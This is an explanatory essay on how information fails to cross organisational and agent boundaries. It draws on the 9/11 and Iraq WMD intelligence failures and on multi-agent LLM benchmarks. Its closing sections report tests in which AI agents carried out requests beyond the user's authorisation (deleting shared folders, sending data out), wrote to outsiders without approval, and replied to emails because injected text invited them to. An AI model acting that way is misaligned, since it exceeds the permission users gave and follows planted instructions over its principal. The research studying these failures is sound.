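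In January 2000, the two men attended a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. US intelligence was tracking them but lost them in Bangkok, and on 15 January they landed in Los Angeles.

| When | Fact | Who had it | What kept it there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2000 | "Nawaf" was probably Nawaf al Hazmi | NSA, in its database | The NSA answered requests but did not see researching names as its job, and nobody asked |
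| January 2000 | Mihdhar had a US visa | CIA | A message to the FBI stayed in draft |
| March 2000 | Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | CIA | The officer who had followed the case had moved on to other work |
| January 2001 | Khallad, who helped direct the bombing of the warship USS Cole, had been in Kuala Lumpur with Mihdhar | CIA | The identification appeared only in internal reports that FBI investigators could not read |
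| June 2001 | Mihdhar had links to a suspected terrorist facility | An FBI headquarters analyst | A warning on NSA reports restricted sharing with criminal investigators |
| August 2001 | Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July | FBI headquarters | The analyst believed that criminal investigators could not join the search |

One fact would often have led to the next. The 9/11 Commission pointed out that, with Hazmi's surname, a manager could have asked the State Department to check its records. Those records would have shown that Hazmi also had a US visa, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and on almost the same day.

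The unsent message shows how information can fail to reach others even when someone tries to share it. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), an FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted the message on 5 January 2000, but it was never sent, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. CBS News reported a different explanation from the Justice Department's inspector general, that the officer needed approval from the deputy chief of the CIA's bin Laden unit and never got it. Also on 5 January, another CIA officer sent colleagues a cable stating that the FBI had received the information, so anyone who read it had reason to think the FBI already knew. The CIA's inspectors could not confirm the cable's claim and found no sign that anyone had checked it.

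Within the CIA, dozens of people received the facts, but that did not make it any particular person's job to act on them. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel. The readers included managers, analysts, and officers on loan from the NSA and the FBI. Yet the men were not added to the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted embassies and border posts, until late August 2001. The inspectors blamed heavy workloads, unclear responsibilities and a badly run watchlisting programme.

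The clearest failure to share came on 11 June 2001, at a meeting in New York with the FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing. An FBI analyst whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Jane" showed them three surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken, why the men were being followed, and where the other pictures were. Jane knew little, but she had found the NSA reports linking Mihdhar to the suspected facility. She withheld the link because of the warning on the reports. The agents knew the facility from their investigation of earlier embassy bombings, and the link would have made them very interested in Mihdhar.

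A CIA analyst at the same meeting, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa, his stated plan to visit New York, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and the identification of Khallad. He volunteered none of it, and later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Nobody asked him what he knew, and Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had the answers. Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

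Combining the facts was easy once one person had them. "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, began rereading the Kuala Lumpur files on 24 July, at a colleague's request and in her free time. By 21 August she had found the visa, the New York destination and Hazmi's flight, and she immediately understood what they meant. The next day, the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July.

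Jane then asked the FBI's New York office to look for him, but she marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the Cole investigators read the request and wanted to help. Jane told him that he could not take part and had to destroy his copy. The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. That agent sent a request to Los Angeles on 11 September.

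### The wall

Jane excluded the Cole investigator because of "the wall", a set of limits on contact between intelligence and criminal investigations. According to a statement by the Commission's staff, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Counter-Terrorism Was a ‘Backwater’*, the limits were supposed to stop prosecutors from using the government's broad intelligence-gathering powers to build ordinary criminal cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* traces the barriers to a long-standing determination to prevent the government from spying on people in the United States. So the wall served a worthwhile purpose, as many context boundaries do.

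But the wall did not apply to most of what Jane and Dave knew. A monograph by the Commission's staff, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, examined the Justice Department's 1995 procedures, which officials had blamed for the failure. The procedures did not cover information from the CIA or the NSA, and people had misunderstood them so widely that agencies shared far less than the rules allowed. The monograph concluded that no law had prevented agencies from sharing the facts about the two men.

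The warning that kept Jane from sharing NSA reports in June was a real restriction, but it was broader than necessary. The NSA had put it on all its reports about bin Laden because it was too difficult to work out which ones needed it. Jane could have asked for permission to share the reports and did not. By the time she turned the Cole investigator away in August, the NSA had agreed to let him have its information. He could also have searched for Mihdhar under his existing case. The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved was confused about the rules.

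People therefore withheld much more than the written rules required. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reform, gives a reason to expect this. Officials risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much and nothing for sharing too little. Someone who faces those incentives and doesn't understand a rule does best by staying silent.

The same agencies had shared information better 18 months earlier. In December 1999, after arrests in Jordan and the capture of a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, information about terrorism reached even local police departments and airport managers. The 9/11 Commission attributed this partly to existing worries about computer failures at the turn of the millennium, and at least as much to everyone having seen the arrests on the news. People knew what to look for, so they could tell which facts were worth passing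 on.

### Who will need to know?

The Commission's main criticism of "need to know" was that it requires someone to predict, before sharing a fact, who will need it. The Hazmi and Mihdhar case shows how hard that can be. The CIA learned of Mihdhar's visa in January 2000. The people who most needed that fact in June 2001 were investigating the Cole bombing, which did not happen until October 2000. An official who applied the rule perfectly in January 2000 could not have put them on the distribution list, because their investigation did not exist yet.

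Even a well-informed official would have had trouble judging the value of each fact, because it depended on facts held elsewhere. Mihdhar's link to the facility was most useful to agents who already knew about it, much as one coin in the two-coin example is useful only to someone who can see the other. The person who holds a fact can judge how secret it is, but often can't judge how useful it would be to someone else. The potential user can't judge its usefulness either without knowing that the fact exists.

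The 9/11 Commission described several ways that agencies can hold the pieces of an answer without combining them. Sometimes a fact is available to anyone who asks, but nobody does, as with the NSA's information about Hazmi's name. Sometimes an agency distributes a fact only through a restricted channel. And sometimes a person asks and the holder refuses. The Commission also objected that "need to know" is based on a Cold War assumption that accidental disclosure is a bigger risk than too little sharing. The Commission accepted, however, that spies remained a threat.

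It proposed separating what a report says from how the agency obtained it. An agency would write each report in the most shareable form that was still meaningful, and share that version with as many people as possible. Anyone who wanted the details could ask for them, subject to the network's rules, and the system would record each request. In the terms used for AI agents, this is a sanitised release with a way to ask for more. It would have suited the June meeting, because the Cole investigators could have used the fact that Mihdhar had a US visa without learning anything about the CIA's sources.

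But the Commission thought better sharing would not be enough. It called labels such as "information sharing" too narrow because, in each case it examined, nobody was firmly in charge, with the power to draw facts from every agency and assign the work. The agencies were like hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs for a patient who has no attending physician.

An AI system can have an orchestrator in charge, but its designer still has to predict what information will be needed. In the invoice system, the designer has to choose the reading agent's fields before any invoice arrives.

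### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied the same kind of failure in small groups that had no secrecy rules. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked university students to read descriptions of candidates for student body president, then meet in groups of four to choose the best one. In some groups every member read all the material, while in others each member read only part of it, though the four members together had all of it.

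A simplified example shows how dividing facts among members can mislead a group. Suppose candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. Every member learns all four of B's good points but only two of A's, with no overlap between members on A's. Each member then sees B ahead by four to two, although the group's combined information puts A ahead by eight to four. This arrangement is called a hidden profile. Discussion could reveal that A is better, but Stasser and Titus found that groups tended to choose the candidate their members had preferred at the start.

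Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. The chance that at least one member of the group mentions it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

where n is the number of members who know the fact. For a fact that all four know, that is 76%. For a fact that only one knows, it is 30%. If the right answer depends on four such facts, each known to a different member, the chance that all of them come up is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. So a group can talk at length and spend most of the time on what everyone already knew.

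A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. The hidden-profile groups also mentioned far more of the shared facts than the unshared ones, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups that brought up a larger share of their unshared facts made better decisions. Whether groups talked face to face or through a computer made no difference.

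A fact mentioned in discussion may still not affect the decision. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) distinguish between discussing information and processing it in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, and argue that either can be too limited or too biased. A group may never hear about option A's good points, or may hear about them and dismiss them because its members have already settled on option B.

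### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns the hidden profile into a test for language models called HiddenBench. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents must choose whether to send people in an emergency to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, though it also has a driveway. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

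Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two together mean the bridge will soon flood, and the other two are a reason to avoid the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. None of the four facts rules out a destination on its own, so an agent that considers only what it knows has little reason to think its fact is important. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

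Li and colleagues first tested people and GPT-4.1 on three such tasks. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between pre-discussion and full-information accuracy for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 scored higher than people when given all the facts.

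Across the whole benchmark and 15 models, groups of agents answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, 67.1%, which was still 31 points below its result with full information. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75 points. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's result.

These figures come from problems designed to cause this failure. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 that its agents usually solved when they had all the facts and usually failed when they didn't. They added three tasks of their own and five from experiments on people. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer hidden profiles, so the 50-point gap is not an estimate of what a typical divided system loses.

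Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. For GPT-4.1, it raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and 0.6 in groups of seven. Hidden-profile tasks should get harder as groups grow, because more agents know each shared fact and more separately held facts have to come out. But the trend is rough, since groups of six improved more than groups of five. Each group size also had different tasks, and every size except four had only five or seven of them.

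Longer discussions did not help much. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 23.3% accuracy after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, a difference that could be chance. Telling the agents that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Assigning one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, because those agents had already been pooling their facts well.

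To find out which stage was failing, Li and colleagues ran 18 tasks with different rules for the discussion.

| How the agents discussed | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freely | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| With an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | Not tested |
| In two stages, exchange then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| After every agent disclosed all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% | Not tested |

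In the last row, software attached everything an agent knew to its opening message. The agents then almost always found the answer, so they could notice and combine the facts once they had them. If forced disclosure changed only the sharing stage, GPT-4.1 agents noticed and combined the facts 92.6% of the time once they were shared, but shared the needed facts in only about 4% of free discussions (0.037 ÷ 0.926).

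The two-stage discussion required much less disclosure. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. Asking for an objection probably helps because it gives agents a reason to mention facts that seem minor, such as the height of the river.

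The size of these gains is uncertain, because the unaided groups did surprisingly badly on the 18 tasks. On the main benchmark, groups of four reached 32.1% with GPT-4.1 and 55.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against those figures, the two-stage discussion would still be a large improvement for GPT-4.1 but a more modest one for Gemini.

The most successful method attaches everything each agent knows to its messages, which would abolish a company's security boundaries. The two-stage method fits such a company better because a filter could check one or two facts from each agent far more easily than a full disclosure, though the filter might also remove a fact needed for the answer.

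### Silo-Bench

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, each a calculation on data split equally among 2 to 100 agents. In the simplest group of tasks, such as finding the largest number in a long list, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In a harder group, such as computing a running total, each agent mainly needs data from its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other. Every agent has to submit the complete answer, and the success rate is the share of agents that get it right.

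The researchers tested three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, at six team sizes. The agents communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files, for a total of 54 configurations and 1,620 experiments. Average success rates were 36.9% for DeepSeek, 16.9% for GPT-OSS and 8.2% for Qwen.

To separate the cost of coordination from the difficulty of the task, Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent all the data. They define the relative coordination cost of a team of k agents as

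RCC = 1 − SR(k) ÷ SR(1)

where SR(k) is the team's success rate and SR(1) is the single agent's rate on the same amount of data. This is the capability cost of dividing the data, expressed as a share of what the undivided system achieves. On the simplest tasks, two GPT-OSS agents succeeded 82.0% of the time and a single agent 96.7%, so the relative cost was 1 − 82.0 ÷ 96.7 = 15.2%.

| Number of GPT-OSS agents | One agent can collect | Neighbours exchange | Everyone exchanges |
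| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15.2% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 33.1% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 45.9% | 80.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 62.4% | 100% |

With only two agents, the system lost between 15% and 49% of its performance, even though no security rule applied and either agent could have sent the other all its data in one message.

A relative cost is hard to interpret without the success rates behind it. In the middle column, the cost appears to fall between 50 and 100 agents, but the teams' success rate also fell, from 6% to 5%. The single agent's rate fell further, from 30% to 13.3%, because it had twice as much data to read, so the cost of dividing the data shrank from 24 percentage points to 8.3. The single agent also did poorly with large amounts of data, but it still beat the team in every row of the table.

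Liu and colleagues argue that agents communicate competently and fail mainly at combining the information they receive. They note that agents often chose a sensible way to communicate without instructions. For example, when 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, nearly all sent their results to one agent. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek's answers scored 88.0% for partial correctness but only 62.0% for full success, and the researchers infer that the agents had nearly all the information they needed.

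That inference is weaker than it looks, because partial correctness on those tasks means that an answer came within a set tolerance of the right one. An agent can get close to the total when it lacks one small number, or when it has every number but adds them wrongly.

The records of individual runs are better evidence. Of 301 classified runs, 153 succeeded. In 86, an agent demonstrably received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. In 90, the agents submitted conflicting answers. One team of 100 agents working on a checksum produced 12 different results. These categories overlap, but they show that agents sometimes fail to combine data even after sharing it successfully.

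The most common problem, however, was submitting an answer before gathering enough data, which happened in 112 runs. One agent in a team of 100 heard from 28 others and then answered 208, when the correct figure was 114. That is a failure to obtain facts, or to notice that some were missing. Agents did some checking of their work in over 95% of runs, successful or not, but this did not prevent the problem.

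Putting one agent in charge did not always help either. On the hardest tasks, teams did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader had more data than it could process. An orchestrator that receives every subagent's full results could have the same problem.

### Why the studies blame different stages

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how agents share information, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to how agents combine that information. Much of the difference comes from the agents' tasks. In HiddenBench, an agent does not know that its information is unusual, so it has no obvious reason to mention the height of the river or ask about a dam. Once the agents have shared the facts, they need only a few simple reasoning steps to pick one of a few options. In Silo-Bench, the agents know that the data is divided and that they need the rest, so they start exchanging it at once.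 They then have to calculate an exact result from many pieces, and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

The two studies' findings are also more alike than their conclusions suggest, because Liu and colleagues recorded more runs with premature answers than with miscalculations from complete data. In both studies, agents often settled on an answer without finding out whether another agent had information they lacked.

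The invoice system contains both kinds of work. Handling the urgent tone resembles a HiddenBench task, because the reading agent does not know that the tone matters to an agent that can see the changed account number. Reconciling a month of payments that three agents have handled is closer to Silo-Bench. The company could let the agents collect the figures for the reconciliation and have ordinary software add them up. Software is less help with the urgent tone, because somebody would first have to recognise that it is worth reporting.

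Both studies tested models well behind the current ones. HiddenBench covered models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Silo-Bench covered only three open models, because testing closed ones at that scale would have cost too much. Newer models calculate more reliably, so of the failures in Silo-Bench, miscalculations are probably the most likely to have become rarer. Progress on sharing is harder to predict from general ability. In HiddenBench, neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well its agents would pool them, and the GPT-5 versions did not do substantially better in groups than the smaller, older GPT-4.1 Mini.

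## When an agent lacks the context to judge what it sees

An agent can have the decisive evidence in its context and still misread it because a boundary withholds the information it needs to weigh that evidence. The best-documented human cases of this judgement failure come from the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when British and American officials relied on reports about Iraqi weapons without knowing how unreliable those reports were.

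Suppose a supplier asks the company in the invoice example to pay into a new bank account, and half of all such requests are fraudulent. The planning agent sees a clerk's note: "confirmed by phone". How much that note should reassure it depends on the ratio in this formula:

odds that the request is genuine, after the note = odds before × P(note if genuine) ÷ P(note if fraudulent)

If the clerk dialled the number in the company's register, the note might follow 90% of genuine requests and 1% of fraudulent ones, so the chance of fraud falls from 50% to about 1%. If the clerk dialled the number printed in the email, a fraudster who sent it would have answered, so the note might follow 90% of both kinds of request and the chance of fraud stays at 50%. As before, paying a genuine supplier is worth 10 and paying a fraudster costs 100, so the agent should pay only when the chance of fraud is below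 1 in 11. It should therefore pay in the first case and hold the payment in the second, but the note looks the same in both.

An agent may not know where its evidence came from, how reliable the source is, what is normal, or what the user wanted. In the CaMeL tests, the planners that used readings from the wrong machine had this problem. Judgement failures overlap with coordination failures, because someone else in the system often has the missing context. But an agent with a persuasive report has less reason to look for more information than an agent with no evidence.

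### The report the experts could not see

On 24 September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the group of senior officials that approves Britain's intelligence assessments, took responsibility for its contents. The dossier expressed more certainty about Iraqi chemical weapons than the government's own specialists thought the evidence supported.

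Those specialists worked in the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence. Brian Jones, who ran its branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, came back from leave on 18 September and found his staff worried about the draft. The next day he put their objections in writing. He wrote that they had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued producing chemical agents since 1998, although they judged that it probably had.

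His managers overruled him based on a report that he and his staff were not allowed to read. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, had issued it on 11 September. The report came from "a new source on trial" and described Iraq as speeding up production of chemical and biological agents and building more facilities to make them.

The source had indicated that he would soon provide much more, and SIS hoped he would become a major asset. The Iraq Inquiry, a later investigation of the whole war, quotes the SIS chief, Sir Richard Dearlove, as calling this an "initial, very sensitive, period of development". He explained that SIS wanted as few people as possible to know the source existed during that time, so the report went only to a very small circle of senior readers.

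The managers who had the report therefore lacked the expertise to assess it. Jones's team did not have the report, but according to the Butler Review, the official inquiry into British intelligence on these weapons, it included the few people in the intelligence community who could give an all-round technical judgement of the report's reliability and significance. When the JIC approved the dossier, it had no reason to know that those people had not checked the report.

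Jones (2006), in *What they didn't tell us about WMD*, disputes that last point. He lists several senior officials who did know, including the JIC's chairman and the head of SIS. He also gives a second-hand account, since he was still on leave, of a drafting meeting on 17 September at which Defence Intelligence insisted on making the uncertainty clear, and intelligence chiefs from the Cabinet Office answered that the secret report settled the matter. He believes officials deliberately used the report to get the dossier past the experts, but the Butler Review found no evidence of deliberate distortion.

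SIS withdrew the report in July 2003, along with a second one from the same source. By then it had lost confidence in the chain of people who had passed the information along, and the man supposedly at the end of that chain had denied to SIS officers that he had provided it, as the Iraq Inquiry recounts. According to the Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, the prime minister, Tony Blair, and the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, who had relied on the report, learned of its withdrawal only through the Butler Review a year later.

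In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), Lord Butler said that Jones's concerns were justified and that the experts should have seen the report. His review accepted that SIS had good reason to protect the source. But it found that any obstacles to letting a few specialists read the report could have been overcome, and concluded that keeping it from them had made the dossier's claims about chemical weapons production stronger than the intelligence justified.

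The secrecy also hurt SIS. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* records the review's finding that secrecy had deprived the service of expertise that would have helped it assess its own source. *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) explains that SIS particularly needed that help because it had no analysts of its own and depended on "Requirements" officers to check what its spies produced. A case officer tends to develop a bond of loyalty with an agent, so someone more detached has to judge the agent's reports. After the Cold War, SIS lost a quarter of its staff and budget, including 40% of its senior staff, and put the Requirements sections under the managers who ran the operations. The internal check was therefore weak in September 2002, when secrecy ruled out an external one.

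The review recommended that officials always look for ways to let the best available experts examine technical reports, even when a source needs protection. This would have added a handful of readers, chosen for what they could contribute, rather than sharing the reports generally. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) accepted the recommendation. SIS and the Defence Intelligence Staff agreed a procedure for distributing a sensitive report more widely when necessary, and the government extended the procedure to other agencies. The intelligence agencies also began to standardise their terms for describing sources.

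Jones writes that the experts rejected the report within hours when they eventually saw it, though he learned this later and did not witness it. Even if he is right, a rejection in 2002 would have changed the dossier's certainty more than its direction, because the experts also thought Iraq had probably produced chemical agents. Restricting their access led the dossier to present that judgment almost as fact. The judgment itself was wrong. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial chemical stockpiles and no credible sign that production had resumed after 1991.

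### What people knew about Curveball

American intelligence made a similar mistake about biological weapons, and the surviving record shows in more detail who knew what. The WMD Commission, which the US president set up to explain the errors, described what happened in its *Case Study* on Iraq.

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. The foreign service questioned him and sent summaries to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. He had made it all up. He claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time.

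The foreign service refused to let the Americans question him, saying he would not speak to them. The Defense Department's service didn't try to check him. Its officials regarded themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. Analysts could establish that his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had been where he said or why he was talking. They left those questions to the service, which was in no position to answer them either.

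Warnings about Curveball accumulated. In May 2000, an American officer on loan to the CIA met him for a medical test and noticed that he was hungover. Curveball also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had given his lack of English as a reason no meeting was possible. By early 2001, the foreign service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002, a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route that his mobile factories supposedly used.

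| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The CIA's weapons analysts | The reports and the early warnings | Any chance to question Curveball |
| Analysts at other agencies | The reports | The warnings in the CIA's operational messages |
| CIA officers who dealt with the foreign service | The warnings | Knowledge of how heavily the official assessment relied on him |
| Colin Powell, the secretary of state | Conclusions based on the reports | The warnings |

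In the autumn of 2002, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the foreign intelligence service, who told him that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The division chief says he passed this on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the government had plenty of other evidence. He misjudged the warning's importance because he did not know how much others had relied on Curveball. He says he learned that only when he saw a draft of the speech Powell gave to the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

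The division chief says he then warned the CIA's deputy director in person and mentioned the problem to the director by telephone the night before the speech. The deputy director does not remember any such meeting, and the director denies that he and the division chief discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission found that serious doubts were widely known inside the CIA, but found no evidence that the agency's leaders told Powell about them, even as he spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his text.

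### Repetition that looks like confirmation

The agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 attributed its claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other sources had supplied one each. Readers of CIA reports usually could not tell whether a series of similar reports came from several people or from one.

Removing details about sources can make an analyst much too confident. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A single report raises the chance to 43%, and three independent reports raise it to 87%. Three reports from one man telling the same story leave it at about 43%, but if the analyst's agency removes the details that identify him, the analyst may well arrive at 87%. A company's AI agents could make the same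 mistake with three summaries of a single email.

Labels also lost their intended meaning when they reached new readers. The assessment called Curveball a defector whom the intelligence agencies "deemed credible". The phrase apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take it as a judgement of the man himself.

A warning that everyone is free to read can still fail if it isn't attached to the reports it concerns, as happened with another informant. In May 2002, the Defense Department's service issued a notice that a source connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, was a fabricator. It did not recall his report on mobile laboratories or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which reports it applied to. By July they were using his information again, and it reached both the October assessment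 and Powell's speech. An official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings held to check the speech, but said nothing because he did not realise that the passage under discussion came from that source.

A bad report can also affect judgements about other subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports pushed them the other way. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Anyone who read the biological and chemical assessments as independent evidence was therefore partly counting Curveball twice.

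### When more context did not help

The commission's evidence suggests that sharing the warnings would not have exposed Curveball, because the CIA's weapons analysts saw many of them and still believed him. They dismissed the wall in the satellite images as possibly a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive American satellites. At a heated meeting in December 2002, an officer from the division that dealt with the foreign service argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time. The leading biological weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. She appears to have won the argument, partly because the official who had called the meeting regarded her as the expert on the case.

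The WMD Commission mostly blamed analysts' assumptions. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and they had come to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. The commission contrasted this with the failures before 11 September 2001, when agencies held separate pieces of information. It concluded that the problem in the Iraq case was that most analysts were thinking the same thing.

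So withholding the warnings probably did more harm to Powell than to the CIA's analysts. Powell was looking for weak claims to cut, and a plain statement that the main source might be a liar would have given him one. The analysts had much of the relevant context and explained it away. The commission suggested more discussion between analysts and the officers who handle sources, since passing on the messages had not been enough.

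### Who decides what a job requires

The people who set these boundaries also lacked context. SIS could not fully judge how valuable an expert's reading would be without getting one. Similarly, the officers in Feynman's account of Oak Ridge did not know enough physics to see that withholding it was dangerous.

Feynman's recollections suggest that people work better and more safely when they understand what they are doing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, took the opposite view in his memoirs. His rule was that each person should know everything needed for the job and nothing else. He argued that this improved efficiency as well as security because it kept people focused on their own work. Both men had reasons for their views, and neither offered a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

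Groves's rule can be reconciled with Feynman's experience at Oak Ridge. Workers who handled uranium solution needed to know what made it dangerous, so under the rule they should have been told the physics. The rule failed because someone who did not understand the danger decided what the job required. A company that restricts what its agents know has the same problem if the person who writes the access rules has never handled a disputed invoice.

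### Agents with no history to go on

An AI agent often has to judge whether a request falls within the permission its user gave, and users tend to state that permission loosely. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested whether agents judge this more accurately when they can see how the permission has worked in practice.

They prepared 300 scenarios involving email, programming, project management and finance. In each one, the user first authorised the agent to handle a certain kind of request from a certain person, without listing what the permission excluded. That person eventually asked for something the permission didn't cover. In 82 scenarios the request was for a different kind of action with similar risk, and in 89 it was for a riskier kind. In the other 129, carrying out the request would have meant destroying something, impersonating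 someone or sending data out. For example, a user might let an agent reschedule meetings for a colleague, who later asks the agent to delete a shared folder.

Some agents received this request straight after the user's authorisation. Others first received one, three, five or ten ordinary requests from the same person, all covered by that authorisation.

| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out: no history | Out-of-scope requests carried out: with history |
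| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

With a history, Claude made about three-quarters fewer errors, GPT-5.4 a third fewer and Gemini a quarter fewer. There were about 300 scenarios, so even Gemini's 8-point drop is probably not due to chance. The agents still carried out 93% to 94% of legitimate requests, compared with 92% to 95% without a history, so they had not simply become reluctant to act.

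The history contained no refusals and no explanation of the limits. It presumably helped by showing what this person normally asked for, so a request to delete a folder stood out after five requests to move a meeting. An accountant uses the same kind of background to notice when an invoice looks wrong for a particular supplier.

The result matters for context boundaries because new subagents usually start without such a record, much like the agents in the middle column. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a single agent at the start of a working relationship, not a subagent whose orchestrator had already screened the request. An orchestrator that catches most out-of-scope requests would make the subagent's ignorance less dangerous.

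An attacker can also write part of an agent's history. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that a person who shapes the early exchanges could lead the agent to accept a wider permission than the user intended. A company that gives its agents more history therefore has to consider who contributed to it.

### A missing instruction

Sometimes the missing context is a single sentence from the user. For another test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an email from outside the organisation and makes two requests. One is an internal job the user has authorised, such as creating a ticket, and the other is a message to the outsider that the user has not approved, such as confirming a commitment to a vendor.

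When the user described only what the agent was authorised to do, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages required sign-off, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. The agents usually completed the authorised job in both cases.

The messages the agent sent in the version without the rule may not all have been mistakes. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, and a new human assistant might well have replied to the vendor. This makes the result more useful to a company, because it suggests that some apparent failures of judgement come from instructions that leave out something the user takes for granted. Adding the rule takes almost no effort and discloses no secret. But an instruction can also be too broad, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note. An agent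 that needs approval for every external message will keep some suppliers waiting for routine replies.

An agent that has the user's instruction may still not follow it. In a third test, the user asked only for a summary of certain emails, some of which invited the assistant to send a reply. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, sent one in 49.8% of cases when the email merely said a reply would be fine, and in 54.0% when it claimed that somebody had authorised the assistant to reply. A version of the model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying in 85.1% and 88.2% of cases. Both models had the user's request in their context but, like the CIA's analysts, did not use the information they had to reach a better judgement.

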